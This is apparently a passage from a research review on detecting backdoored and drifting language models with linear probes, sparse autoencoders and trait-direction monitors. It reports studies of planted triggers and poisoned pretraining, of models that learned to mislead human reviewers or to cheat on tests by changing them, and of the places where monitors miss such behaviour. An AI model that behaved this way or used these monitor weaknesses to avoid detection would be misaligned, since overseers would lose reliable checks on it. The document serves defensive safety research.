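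When the clean prompts had no false trigger, probes scored well even on the input vectors, before any layer had processed them. Adding the false trigger as a control reduced that initial score to chance, and performance then improved over the first few layers. For almost every backdoor, it levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers. The best AUROC across layers had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993 with either set of clean prompts.

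These scores support the one-direction view across many more backdoors than Anthropic studied, but the test was easier. The probes were trained on prompts that contained the trigger, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model would not have. The false trigger also contained only the last word of the phrase, so a probe could succeed by recognising the whole phrase, because any language model might represent "copper Tuesday" differently from "Tuesday". Reese and colleagues probed only backdoored models, and without a clean one we cannot subtract c₀.

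Detection depended heavily on where the target phrase appeared in the poisoned training examples. When the phrase came immediately after the trigger, the mean best AUROC was 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.003. When it could come anywhere later, the mean was 0.865 and the standard deviation 0.035. Target position had a correlation of 0.94 with AUROC, compared with only 0.32 for using LoRA and almost none for the learning rate or the share of poisoned data.

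The argument about next-token scores predicts this kind of gap. If the target follows immediately, its first token must already be likely at the position the probe reads, but it need not be if the target can come later.

Part of the gap may instead come from the labels. Reese and colleagues counted a prompt as positive only if it contained the trigger and the model produced the target within the next 50 tokens. Triggered prompts with a slower response joined the negatives. Suppose a probe detects the trigger perfectly but carries no information about timing, and suppose there are as many clean prompts as triggered ones. If a share q of the triggered prompts produces the target in time, there are 1 − q slow prompts among the negatives for each clean one. Positives always score above clean prompts and win half of their comparisons with slow ones, so

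AUROC = (1 + (1 − q)/2) / (1 + (1 − q)) = (3 − q) / (4 − 2q)

| Triggered prompts that produce the target within 50 tokens | AUROC of a perfect trigger detector |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.95 |
| 75% | 0.90 |
| 63% | 0.865 |
| 50% | 0.83 |

If 63% of triggered prompts produced the target in time, the rule could account for the whole gap. That rate is plausible for a phrase that the model has learned to insert at a random point. However, a higher success rate should mean fewer slow prompts and a higher AUROC, and the correlation between success rate and AUROC was −0.197 among backdoors with a variable target position. This is weaker evidence against the explanation if the success rate was measured over longer outputs than the labels, as it may have been. Scoring the same probes again without the slow prompts would settle whether the rule explains the gap.

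The rule probably had little effect on the directions. Mixing some triggered prompts into the negative group shortens the difference between the means but does not change its direction, as long as slow and fast prompts have similar average activations.

Labels can matter even more when the behaviour is less mechanical. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, an open model that could cheat on programming problems by changing the tests. When they trained monitors to recognise only successful cheating, the monitors detected cheating attempts with an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.65. When they labelled every attempt as positive, successful or not, the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.998. A low score can therefore reflect how positive cases were defined rather than a lack of information in the activations.

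Reese and colleagues also searched for a backdoor without labels, in a small question-answering model with the trigger "playfully". They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that decompose activations into many features, each active on few inputs. If one feature represented the backdoor, the trigger should have changed the set of active features more in this model than in a clean one. The two models did differ, but they also differed on harmless text, so the researchers could not attribute any feature to the trigger. They searched only at neutral words elsewhere in the text, such as a year or a city's name, where the backdoor may have little effect. Even so, a direction that labelled examples reveal easily may be hard to find without them.

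### Whether the signal comes from planting the backdoor

The main objection to generalising from these experiments is that researchers planted every backdoor. They trained the models on many examples in which a single cue separated two sharply different behaviours, and few other patterns in the data can have been as consistent. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the strength of the signal could be partly an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor, and left open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have a similar feature. The TrojAI results cannot settle this question, because all of those models' backdoors also came from training on poisoned examples.

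*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested the method on misleading behaviour that nobody had planted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. To imitate hurried human reviewers, Wen and colleagues based a 7-billion-parameter model's reward on only the two simplest tests for each programming problem. The training barely made its programs more correct, but it made the incorrect ones more convincing. Human reviewers accepted 48% of the incorrect programs, up from 30% before training.

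Wen and colleagues then tried to separate correct from incorrect outputs with a modified version of Anthropic's probe. They replaced the simple projection with a small neural network, searched over layers and training settings, and reported the best score. The detector worked well on a sleeper agent but was not much better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. They concluded that a detector's success on deliberately planted behaviour is a poor guide to its success on misleading behaviour that arises by itself.

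That conclusion is a reasonable warning about benchmarks, but the experiment does not show that the misleading behaviour lacks a direction. A sleeper agent can detect from the prompt alone whether the trigger applies, whereas whether a program is wrong depends on the solution to a hard problem that the model has often failed to solve. Its activations may therefore contain no information about which of its programs are wrong, in which case no probe could identify them.

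The comparison was also within one checkpoint, where a constant shift bₖ would cancel. So the result has little bearing on whether a probe could detect the training itself by comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint.

A probe can also fail because the examples used to fit it are ambiguous. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained the open model Gemma-2-9B on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. Training rewarded the model for reporting the bit truthfully to a user who identified as an ally and falsely to a rival. The word "rival" worked much like a trigger, although the model learned its effect from rewards rather than from poisoned examples. After training, the model gave a false answer on every rival prompt in the test.

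Jayabahu fitted one probe for the true bit on ally prompts alone and another on both ally and rival prompts. On new rival prompts, the first had an AUROC of 0.006 and the second 1.000. An AUROC of 0.006 means the first probe still separated the two bit values almost perfectly, but in reverse order. The true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same for an ally and opposite for a rival, so ally prompts alone cannot determine which of them the probe measures. Anthropic's two sentences are ambiguous in a similar way.

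This shows that the choice of fitting examples can decide whether a probe transfers, but it does not explain Wen and colleagues' result, since reversing a detector that scores close to 0.5 does not improve it. Jayabahu cites probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) fitted on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. These probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception outside the fitting data, so probes can transfer well in at least some settings.

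Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tested Anthropic's method on two small models that were hostile on one topic. The method detected one nearly every time and mostly missed the other, but it also often flagged the unmodified model.

### From a trigger to diffuse change

None of these experiments tests whether a direction found with a trigger also detects drift. A direct test would be to fit a probe like Anthropic's on the starting checkpoint, then project the checkpoint displacement of a model with emergent misalignment onto it. The control would be a harmless fine-tune of similar size. A much larger projection for the misaligned model than for the control would be evidence of a shared direction.

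There is better evidence that a detector can detect a diffuse change if it is trained on examples of that change. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) made two LoRA versions of each of three open models, one trained on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking, in which an answer satisfies the grading criteria without doing what the user wanted. They ran both versions on the same prompts, decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders, and trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify which version had produced them.

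They then applied the classifiers to models trained on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples. The classifiers had not been trained on activations from these models, but their average score still rose with the share of reward-hacking examples, though it levelled off at the higher shares in the Qwen model. The team also compared the monitor's classifications with GPT-4o's labels for the answers, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad answers caught. The F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for models trained on any reward-hacking data.

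No trigger was involved, so a linear readout can evidently detect a change that affects a model's answers in general. But the mixed models learned from the same kind of reward-hacking data as the classifier's examples, so the classifier was detecting weaker versions of a known change. Jiang and colleagues point out that the labels record which version of the model produced a text, not whether the text contains a hack. The classifier may therefore be measuring something close to the difference between two fine-tuned models. That is useful for detecting drift, but it requires examples of the drift in advance, whereas Anthropic's probe needed no examples of the backdoor.

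## The case that a trigger works through several directions

A direction that detects a backdoor at one layer may reveal little about how the trigger changes the answer. The trigger's signal passes through dozens of layers, and it could point one way where the model detects the phrase, another way in the later layers that carry this information forward, and a third way where the model selects the next word. If so, a probe for the behaviour that the backdoor produces could miss the trigger through much of the model. The main evidence comes from three 2026 studies by a group at Inria, a French public research institute for computer science, of a harmless backdoor that switches a model's output from English to French or German.

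### A Latin trigger planted in pretraining

The backdoor is in Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Most researchers plant backdoors through fine-tuning, but Gaperon's developers put theirs in the pretraining data, the trillions of tokens of general text the models first learned from. *Gaperon* (2025) describes 25,600 English passages that switch to French after a three-word Latin phrase, and another 25,600 that switch to German after a different phrase. The models saw each passage once. On 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 98.9% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model and the German one 98.3%. In the smallest model, both worked about 90% of the time.

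A language switch is convenient to study because it is harmless and easy to measure. But the poisoned passages are spread throughout pretraining, so there is no clean starting checkpoint for computing c₀, the contrast that the trigger phrase would produce without a backdoor. The Inria researchers often compare the real trigger with scrambled or imitation triggers instead.

### From the trigger's words to a single token

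The researchers traced the signal with activation patching. They ran the model on a triggered prompt and saved its activations. They then ran it on a corrupted prompt, in which the trigger does not work, and replaced one activation with the corresponding saved one. If French became more likely, that activation carried part of the trigger's effect.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, applied this method to the French trigger in the 8B model, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They corrupted the prompts by replacing the trigger with random noise, then measured the average next-token score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. The median difference was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with the noise, so an activation that raises the difference to 2.3 recovers half of the effect.

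When only the activation at the trigger's last token was restored, recovery rose steeply between layers 3 and 7. Restoring the activations at all nine trigger tokens recovered almost everything from layer 0. The information is therefore present in the words from the start, and the early layers gather it at the last token. This gathering is spread across many attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer to collect information from earlier tokens. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%.

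The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six orders of its three words, and 70% of the time when the phrase was fully reversed. Shuffling the tokens across word boundaries mostly disabled it. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that attention heads first assemble each word and then add the results into the residual stream, where the order of addition makes no difference. If they are right, the trigger's signal begins as a sum of several vectors.

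In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the same process in all three sizes of model. As controls, they used imitation Latin phrases with the same number of tokens as the trigger. The signal formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. To test whether the heads that respond to the trigger also serve ordinary language processing, they ranked all the heads by patching effect twice, first comparing the real trigger with an imitation, then comparing French and English contexts that contained no trigger.

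In the 8B model, the top tens of the two rankings shared five heads for French and six for German. The Jaccard indices (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either) are 0.33 and 0.43. Two random lists of ten from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. Across the three model sizes, the overlap ranged from three to six heads. Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger. It made no clear difference for French in the two larger models, perhaps because a model trained on so much French has other ways to produce it.

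### Why language probes still classify the text as English

The trigger relies partly on ordinary language heads, but a probe for French does not reliably detect it. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer on 30 pairs of English and French sentences. The probes classified natural French correctly at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability they gave to French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and returned to about 1 only at the last layer.

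The trigger's effect still depended on those layers. Replacing the activation at the trigger's last token with a noise-corrupted one at any single layer removed the whole effect. Using ordinary English words instead of noise removed about 95% of it at the layers the researchers checked. They concluded that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal (perpendicular) to the direction that separates French from English. If so, a probe for French would not detect it.

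The last layer's MLP, a sublayer that processes each token separately, then converts the signal into higher scores for French words. It accounted for 62% of the total effect. Attention at layer 17 was next with 22%, but this share varied widely between prompts, and switching that attention off did not reliably stop the trigger from working. Lasnier and colleagues also found that an attention head in layer 17 was among those with the largest effects for both triggers.

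The evidence that the signal passes through the last trigger token is strong, but the claim that the trigger direction is orthogonal to the French direction is less secure. Kulumba and colleagues computed a French-minus-English direction from each sentence pair and found that these directions agreed only in layers 0 to 5. From layer 16 to layer 29 there was no stable French direction to compare with the trigger, so they treat the patching results as their main evidence.

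The probe scores may also have a simpler explanation. In the sentence pairs, the text is always in the language the model would continue in, so the probe could be tracking either the language of the text or the language of the continuation, the same kind of ambiguity as in Jayabahu's game. A triggered prompt is mostly English text that is about to continue in French. A probe that tracks the language of the text so far should classify it as English until the last layer, where the activation must encode the next token. The researchers found this pattern. Fitting a probe on ordinary translation requests, which also come just before a change of language, could distinguish the two explanations.

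### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

If the signal passes through one position, the next step is to decompose the activation there. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the 1B and 8B models at three sites: a layer's attention output, its MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer. (The Inria studies call the smallest model 1B.) The team looked for features that were active at the last token of English prompts ending in "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", or in the German trigger, but inactive on translation requests and ordinary pretraining text.

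Many features passed this test almost perfectly. One feature in the residual stream at layer 15 of the 8B model was active on every French-triggered prompt, and 99.8% of its activations were on such prompts. With 5,000 triggered prompts, that is about ten false alarms in roughly 100 million tokens of other text, so the feature would be useful even if triggers were very rare. But the comparison text contained no imitation or scrambled triggers, so the feature may only recognise the Latin words.

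Antoun and colleagues therefore also tested whether the features controlled the switch. In the ablation test, they zeroed up to ten of the best-scoring features on triggered prompts and measured how much less often the model wrote in the target language. In the steering test, they added one feature's direction to the activations on prompts without a trigger and counted how often the model switched. Each test used 100 prompts. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, from four autoencoders at each site.

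| Trigger | Site | Best F1 as a detector | Switches caused by steering | Largest fall after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

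The contrast between sites also holds within single autoencoders, although the best detector and the best intervention at a site could come from different ones. In one autoencoder on the attention output, a feature detected the French trigger perfectly, but ablation left the rate of French at 97% or above and steering produced French 1% of the time. In one autoencoder on the residual stream, the best detector had an F1 of 0.999, ablation cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and steering with one feature produced French 89% of the time.

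The structure of a transformer helps explain the difference between sites. The residual stream at layer 15 still carries the signal that formed in layers 3 to 7. The attention sublayer at layer 15 can respond to that signal, so its output can be an excellent detector. But deleting that output leaves the original signal in the residual stream, where later layers can still use it.

These are the best results from a search, and they depend on which autoencoder is used. At layer 15, two of the four residual-stream autoencoders could not be used for a valid ablation test because passing the activations through them already stopped most or all of the switching. A third could suppress French but hardly ever induce it. A different autoencoder design detected both triggers about as well and could suppress the German switch, but it had almost no control over the French one.

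The German results show that suppressing a behaviour and inducing it are also different. In the residual-stream autoencoder with the strongest French results, ablation cut the rate of German from 92% to zero, but steering never produced any. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German made up less than 1% of the models' training data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the autoencoders they trained on text without triggers included a feature that made the same model write German 93% of the time. A single direction can therefore make the model write German, but it is not the direction that best suppresses the German trigger.

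That autoencoder also suggests that detecting a trigger is separate from choosing the output language. The same feature was its best detector for both the French and German triggers. A feature that responds equally to both triggers cannot by itself determine which language follows, so something else must. In the 8B model, 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared had at least one feature that detected both triggers well. In the 1B model, none of the 10 layers compared had one.

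At layer 31, the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were correct. It mainly raised the scores of common French words. With this feature and the two other candidates ablated, the model produced French 77% of the time, compared with 71% without ablation. Steering with any of the three produced French at most 3% of the time. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a language selection that has already happened.

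The Inria group's "several directions" mostly have different functions and occur at different layers. At a single layer, one direction can account for most of the suppression. Ablating one residual-stream feature at layer 15 achieved 90 of the 92 points of suppression for German and 67 of the 79 for French. The group did not measure the participation ratio of the trigger's movement at any layer.

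### Why the best detector is often a poor control

Detection and control can need different directions even at the same layer and site. Suppose triggered and untriggered activations differ by (2, 1) on average, and the two coordinates vary independently within each group, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The best linear detector divides each coordinate's gap by its variance, which gives (0.5, 4). It relies mainly on the second coordinate, which has a smaller gap but much less noise. If the variation is normally distributed, this detector has an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for the difference in means.

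To make an untriggered activation resemble a triggered one, though, we would add (2, 1). The detector's direction is 56 degrees away from (2, 1), and adding that direction instead would move the activation mostly along the second coordinate, into a region where triggered activations are rare.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two kinds in three language models, for truthfulness and sentiment. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detection was not the best one for steering. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that the angle between the detecting and controlling directions depends on the behaviour. It is near zero for the format of an answer, but about 83 degrees for hallucination,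 where a model invents facts about things that do not exist.

In fine-tuned backdoors with harmful effects, the feature that suppresses the behavior can also differ from the one that induces it. For a backdoor triggered by a country's name, Mahmoud and colleagues found that suppressing one sparse autoencoder feature reduced the success rate by 81%, but amplifying it on clean prompts never produced the harmful advice. Suppressing another feature reduced the success rate by only 14%, but amplifying it produced the advice 78% of the time. However, for a backdoor that misclassified the sentiment of a text, a single feature both suppressed and induced the behavior.

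Mahmoud and colleagues also took the difference in means from one backdoor and applied it to others. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, subtracting it reduced the success rate by 77%. Subtracting it had no effect on the sentiment backdoor, even though adding it produced the sentiment behaviour on 61% of clean prompts. This is evidence against one direction that controls every backdoor, but the sentiment backdoor could still have a direction of its own.

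### Would a probe fitted to the trigger still work?

Defenders of the one-direction view can reasonably reply to the Gaperon results that a probe for French misses a signal perpendicular to the French direction, but a probe along another direction could still detect it. If the trigger adds sₖv to the activation, the score along v rises by sₖ times the length of v, whatever angle v makes with the direction of any familiar concept. A probe fitted on triggered and untriggered examples can find v even if nobody knows what v represents.

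The autoencoder study supports this reply, because it found that the trigger was linearly readable at layer 26, where the language probes still classified triggered prompts as English. The best single feature at that layer detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.96. Reaching that score required an autoencoder trained on data with extra triggered examples, and most such autoencoders at this layer did much worse.

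The Gaperon results therefore matter more for probes built from a known concept. Anthropic's defection probe, unlike the TrojAI probes, is of this kind. It could work only because the sleeper agents' activations moved partly along its direction. The Inria group did not test a closer counterpart to Anthropic's method in Gaperon, which would contrast statements about whether the model is about to write in French.

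Someone who does not know the trigger might use autoencoders trained on text without triggers. At layer 15, Antoun and colleagues found features in such autoencoders that detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.82 and the German one with an F1 of 0.91. But they used triggered prompts to pick out those features, and an auditor without the trigger would have to find them among tens of thousands of others.

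When the trigger is known, a single direction per layer can be enough to remove a backdoor. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma and Qwen. At each layer, they computed a difference-in-means direction b between triggered and ordinary responses, scaled to length 1. In its simplest form, their method replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − b(bᵀW), so the matrix can no longer write along b. The full method, NEEDLE, reduced the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen.

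However, for one attack on Gemma, b overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so the simple edit also raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. Protecting a single refusal direction helped only a little, while the full method, which protects four, cut the increase to 6 points. Kim and colleagues also edited more than 20 layers, each with its own b. They computed b from the responses, so it may represent the backdoor's output as much as the recognition of the trigger.

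Research on image models offers a similar compromise between the two views. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that one direction controls the backdoor in each model, but that the earliest layers do not represent a trigger covering the whole image in a unified way. In those layers, different parts of the image activate different features, and one direction can represent the trigger only after attention has combined these features.

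None of the researchers who created these backdoors were trying to hide them from probes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) indicates that a backdoor may lack a linear signal if its designer works to avoid one.

It is unclear how far the Gaperon results extend to fine-tuned backdoors. Gaperon learned its triggers while it was learning French, which may be why they work through its ordinary language heads. Fine-tuning changes a model that is already trained, and if the update is low-rank, that constraint could make the resulting signal more concentrated. The payload may also matter, because an English-French model routinely writes French, whereas safety training usually suppresses the behaviour that a harmful backdoor releases. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts of a model in the same way, and the full path from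 trigger to output is known for only one trigger in one model.

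## The case that gradual drift has one main direction

Drift has no trigger phrase to add or remove, so researchers often choose a direction in advance and measure how far fine-tuning moves a model along it. Many use persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a persona direction for one named trait, such as evil or sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). If every harmful fine-tune moved a model in the same direction, a probe along one such vector could detect them all.

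### Persona vectors

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find a persona vector for evil. The model answers 20 questions under several differently worded instructions to be evil, and again under instructions to be harmless. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for evil and for coherence, and the researcher discards answers that are garbled or out of character. The researcher then averages each remaining answer's activations over its tokens at one layer. The persona vector v is the mean of these averages for the evil answers minus the mean for the harmless answers.

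The shift that fine-tuning causes along this vector is

shift = (mₖ − m₀)·v / ‖v‖

where m₀ and mₖ are the mean activations at the starting checkpoint and at checkpoint k. This is the part of the checkpoint displacement that lies along v.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between this shift and how strongly the fine-tuned model expressed the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found persona vectors in the open model OLMo-3-7B after only 0.22% of pretraining, long before any fine-tuning. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning can therefore produce a harmful persona by moving the model along a direction that pretraining has already created.

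Gradual drift may still move the model along more than one direction. Beckmann and Butlin note that Chen and colleagues extracted seven vectors in two open models, and that these shifted together during fine-tuning. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B on increasingly wrong answers. In maths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers got worse. They measured drift along eight persona vectors, and dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism moved most in all four subjects they tried. This result could come from one broad movement that overlaps with all three vectors, or from three separate movements.

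Chen and colleagues also proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to find harmful datasets before training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this with two datasets for each of 12 false facts. One came from instructions to assert the fact without ever admitting that it was false, and the other described a world in which it was true. Training on the first caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two had similar projections on every vector. The vectors responded to the falsehood but did not indicate how much harm it would do.

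### One direction across harmful datasets

Persona vectors come from prompts, but researchers can also extract a direction from the misaligned models themselves. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* summarises a study by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who did this for several LoRA versions of one open model, each trained on different harmful data. The difference-in-means directions from these versions had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another in all but four layers. Removing one such direction at every layer cut the rate of misaligned answers in one model from 17% to 0.25%.

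This is strong causal evidence that the direction matters in those models. However, all the models shared a starting checkpoint and a low-rank training method. Soligo and colleagues also cautioned that finding a single effective direction does not rule out a representation with several dimensions.

The agreement also weakens with more varied data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares directions from advice datasets, such as bad medical advice, with directions from other kinds of harmful data. Removing a medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment, but removing a direction taken from an insecure-code model with the same base increased it significantly. A direction that appears universal across advice datasets may therefore be specific to advice.

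### Tracking seven traits during training

The most detailed evidence for one main direction comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They measured four open models repeatedly during training: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

Before any fine-tuning, they extracted a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that opposed it, and paired each with 30 questions. They recorded the activation at the last token of each combined prompt, in a layer where steering worked well, and took the difference between the mean activations for the encouraging and opposing prompts. Unlike Chen and colleagues'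 method, this doesn't require the model to generate answers.

They then fine-tuned the models with rank-16 LoRA. Every ten steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the current checkpoint and averaged the activations. The prompts included questions about microservices, loneliness and favourite music. For each trait direction d, scaled to length 1, the drift score was

Δs = (mₖ − m₀)·d / ‖m₀‖

The models' activations differ in size by a factor of about 80, so dividing by the size of the starting activation made the models comparable. Each checkpoint had seven scores, which together give its position in what Nghiem and colleagues call trait space.

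The calibration runs used four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary maths problems, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the assistant sometimes complied with harmful requests. The test runs used three more: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. Three random seeds for each combination gave 48 calibration runs and 36 test runs. At each checkpoint, the model answered 72 questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the scorable answers were misaligned, which means at least five if all 72 could be scored.

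### How much of the drift lies along one axis

Nghiem and colleagues took the final drift vector from each of the 48 calibration runs and computed the principal components of the set. The first component explained 78.6% of the variance. Drift along it lowered harmlessness and helpfulness and raised power-seeking. That share of the variance implies about 1.5 or 1.6 effective directions out of seven, as measured by the participation ratio.

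But a dominant axis is more likely in trait space because the trait directions overlap. If two trait directions have a cosine of 0.5 and the activations move at random, with no preferred direction, the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 and their first principal component explains 75% of the variance. The seven traits overlap in a similar way. The four desirable ones tend to point in similar directions, as do the other three, and the two groups tend to point away from each other.

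Nghiem and colleagues checked for this effect in three ways. First, they replaced every drift vector with a random one of the same length and projected it onto the same traits. The first component of this random drift explained 54.5% of the variance at the 95th percentile, which is a better baseline for the observed 78.6% than the one seventh that perpendicular traits would give. Next, they corrected the scores for the overlap between traits, a step known as whitening. The first component still explained between 67.2% and 98.3% of the variance within single models, but across all four models together it fell to 56.9%. Part of the apparent agreement between models therefore came from the choice of traits.

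The third check avoided the traits altogether and used the full activations. Here the models differed much more.

| Model | First component, seven traits | First component, full activations | First five components, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 99.6% | 77.9% | 99.5% |
| Qwen | 91.9% | 55.4% | 98.8% |
| Llama | 84.6% | 50.2% | 97.0% |
| Mistral | 94.4% | 36.9% | 96.9% |

These shares give a participation ratio of about 1.5 or 1.6 for Gemma but between 3 and 4.5 for Mistral. Projecting onto seven related traits made Mistral's drift look far simpler than it was.

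Even the figures for full activations rest on only 12 drift vectors per model, from four datasets with three seeds each. Runs that differ only in their seed probably produce nearly the same vector, so there may be little more than four independent observations per model. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, and four points then span at most three dimensions, so it is unsurprising that five components explained almost all the variance.

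The same problem affects how much variance the first component explains. If four datasets moved a model by equal distances in four perpendicular directions, the first component would still explain a third of the variance, close to Mistral's 36.9%. In Nghiem and colleagues' control, it explained only 12.8% to 24.2% of the variance in random drift, but they drew a separate random direction for each of the 12 vectors. A fairer control would use the same random direction for all runs on the same dataset. Gemma's 77.9% would probably exceed the result of that control, but Mistral's 36.9% might not.

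There is better evidence that the axis in trait space is stable. Leaving out any one calibration dataset gave an axis with a cosine similarity of at least 0.989 to the original, and adding the three test datasets gave 0.992. But the axis can be stable across datasets even if different kinds of misalignment don't agree on it. Training Qwen and Gemma on insecure code, the mixture with harmful requests or the sinister number sequences never produced a dangerous checkpoint, so much of the agreement in those models is between harmful advice and training that did little harm.

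### Detecting dangerous checkpoints

For each model, Nghiem and colleagues then built a monitor that predicted the misalignment rate from the seven drift scores and raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%. They calibrated the monitors on the first four datasets and tested them on 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from the other three.

The best version used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and can fit complicated relationships. Another version used ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the inputs. The table compares these monitors with simpler ones.

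| Input to the monitor | Prediction method | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait scores | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven trait scores | Ridge regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Main axis only | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Chen-style evil vector | Ridge regression | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the activation shift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
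| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The choice of traits helped. Seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

The false-alarm rate of 2.0% is low partly because 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints came from the number-sequence runs, which moved the models very little and never made them dangerous. All five false alarms were among the other 95 checkpoints, a rate of 5.3%. Those five came from runs that later became dangerous, so in practice they would have been early warnings.

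The ridge result is the most relevant to whether a single direction can detect drift. A ridge monitor takes a weighted sum of seven projections, which is the same as projecting the checkpoint displacement onto one direction, the weighted sum of the seven trait directions. It is therefore a linear probe on the displacement, and it did much worse than the random forest on the test data.

However, another experiment suggests that its threshold was a bigger problem than its direction. On a further dataset about extreme sports, ridge regression ranked checkpoints almost perfectly within each model, with AUROCs from 0.993 to 1.000. But at the fixed threshold, it flagged all 45 safe checkpoints for Mistral and missed all eight dangerous ones for Qwen. One direction per model was enough to rank these checkpoints by danger, but the calibration data did not show where to set the threshold.

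The direction in which a model moves most is not necessarily the best one for detecting harm. Nghiem and colleagues removed traits one at a time, using only the calibration data to choose which to drop, until only honesty was left. A random forest using honesty alone missed 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 18.9% for the main axis, even though honesty has a weight of only 0.30 in that axis.

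### Harmless training along the same axis

The main axis is a poor harm detector because harmless training also moves models along it. In Llama and Gemma, nearly every dataset produced drift with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the axis, whether or not the model became misaligned. Maths training and bad medical advice moved these models in the same direction but by different distances. In Mistral and Qwen, drift from harmless training was shorter and less closely aligned with the axis.

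Distance along the axis does not reliably separate harmful from harmless training either. A Llama run trained on insecure code and another trained on subtle misinformation ended at almost the same point, but the first gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the second 29.2%. The full monitor could distinguish them because their scores on the seven separate traits differed.

Nghiem and colleagues ran a more careful control with the extreme-sports data, a set of stories that endorse reckless behaviour. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious story for each of the same prompts, and the team trained every model on both versions. The reckless stories led to misalignment rates between 7.4% and 26.4%, and the safe ones to rates below 0.5%. Yet the safe stories caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones in Llama, 65% as much in Qwen, and about a third as much in Mistral and Gemma.

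The seven-trait monitor performed fairly well on these runs, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagging 0.9% of safe ones. This is good evidence that the seven scores contain information about harmful content and not just the amount of training. On Qwen, however, the monitor missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints.

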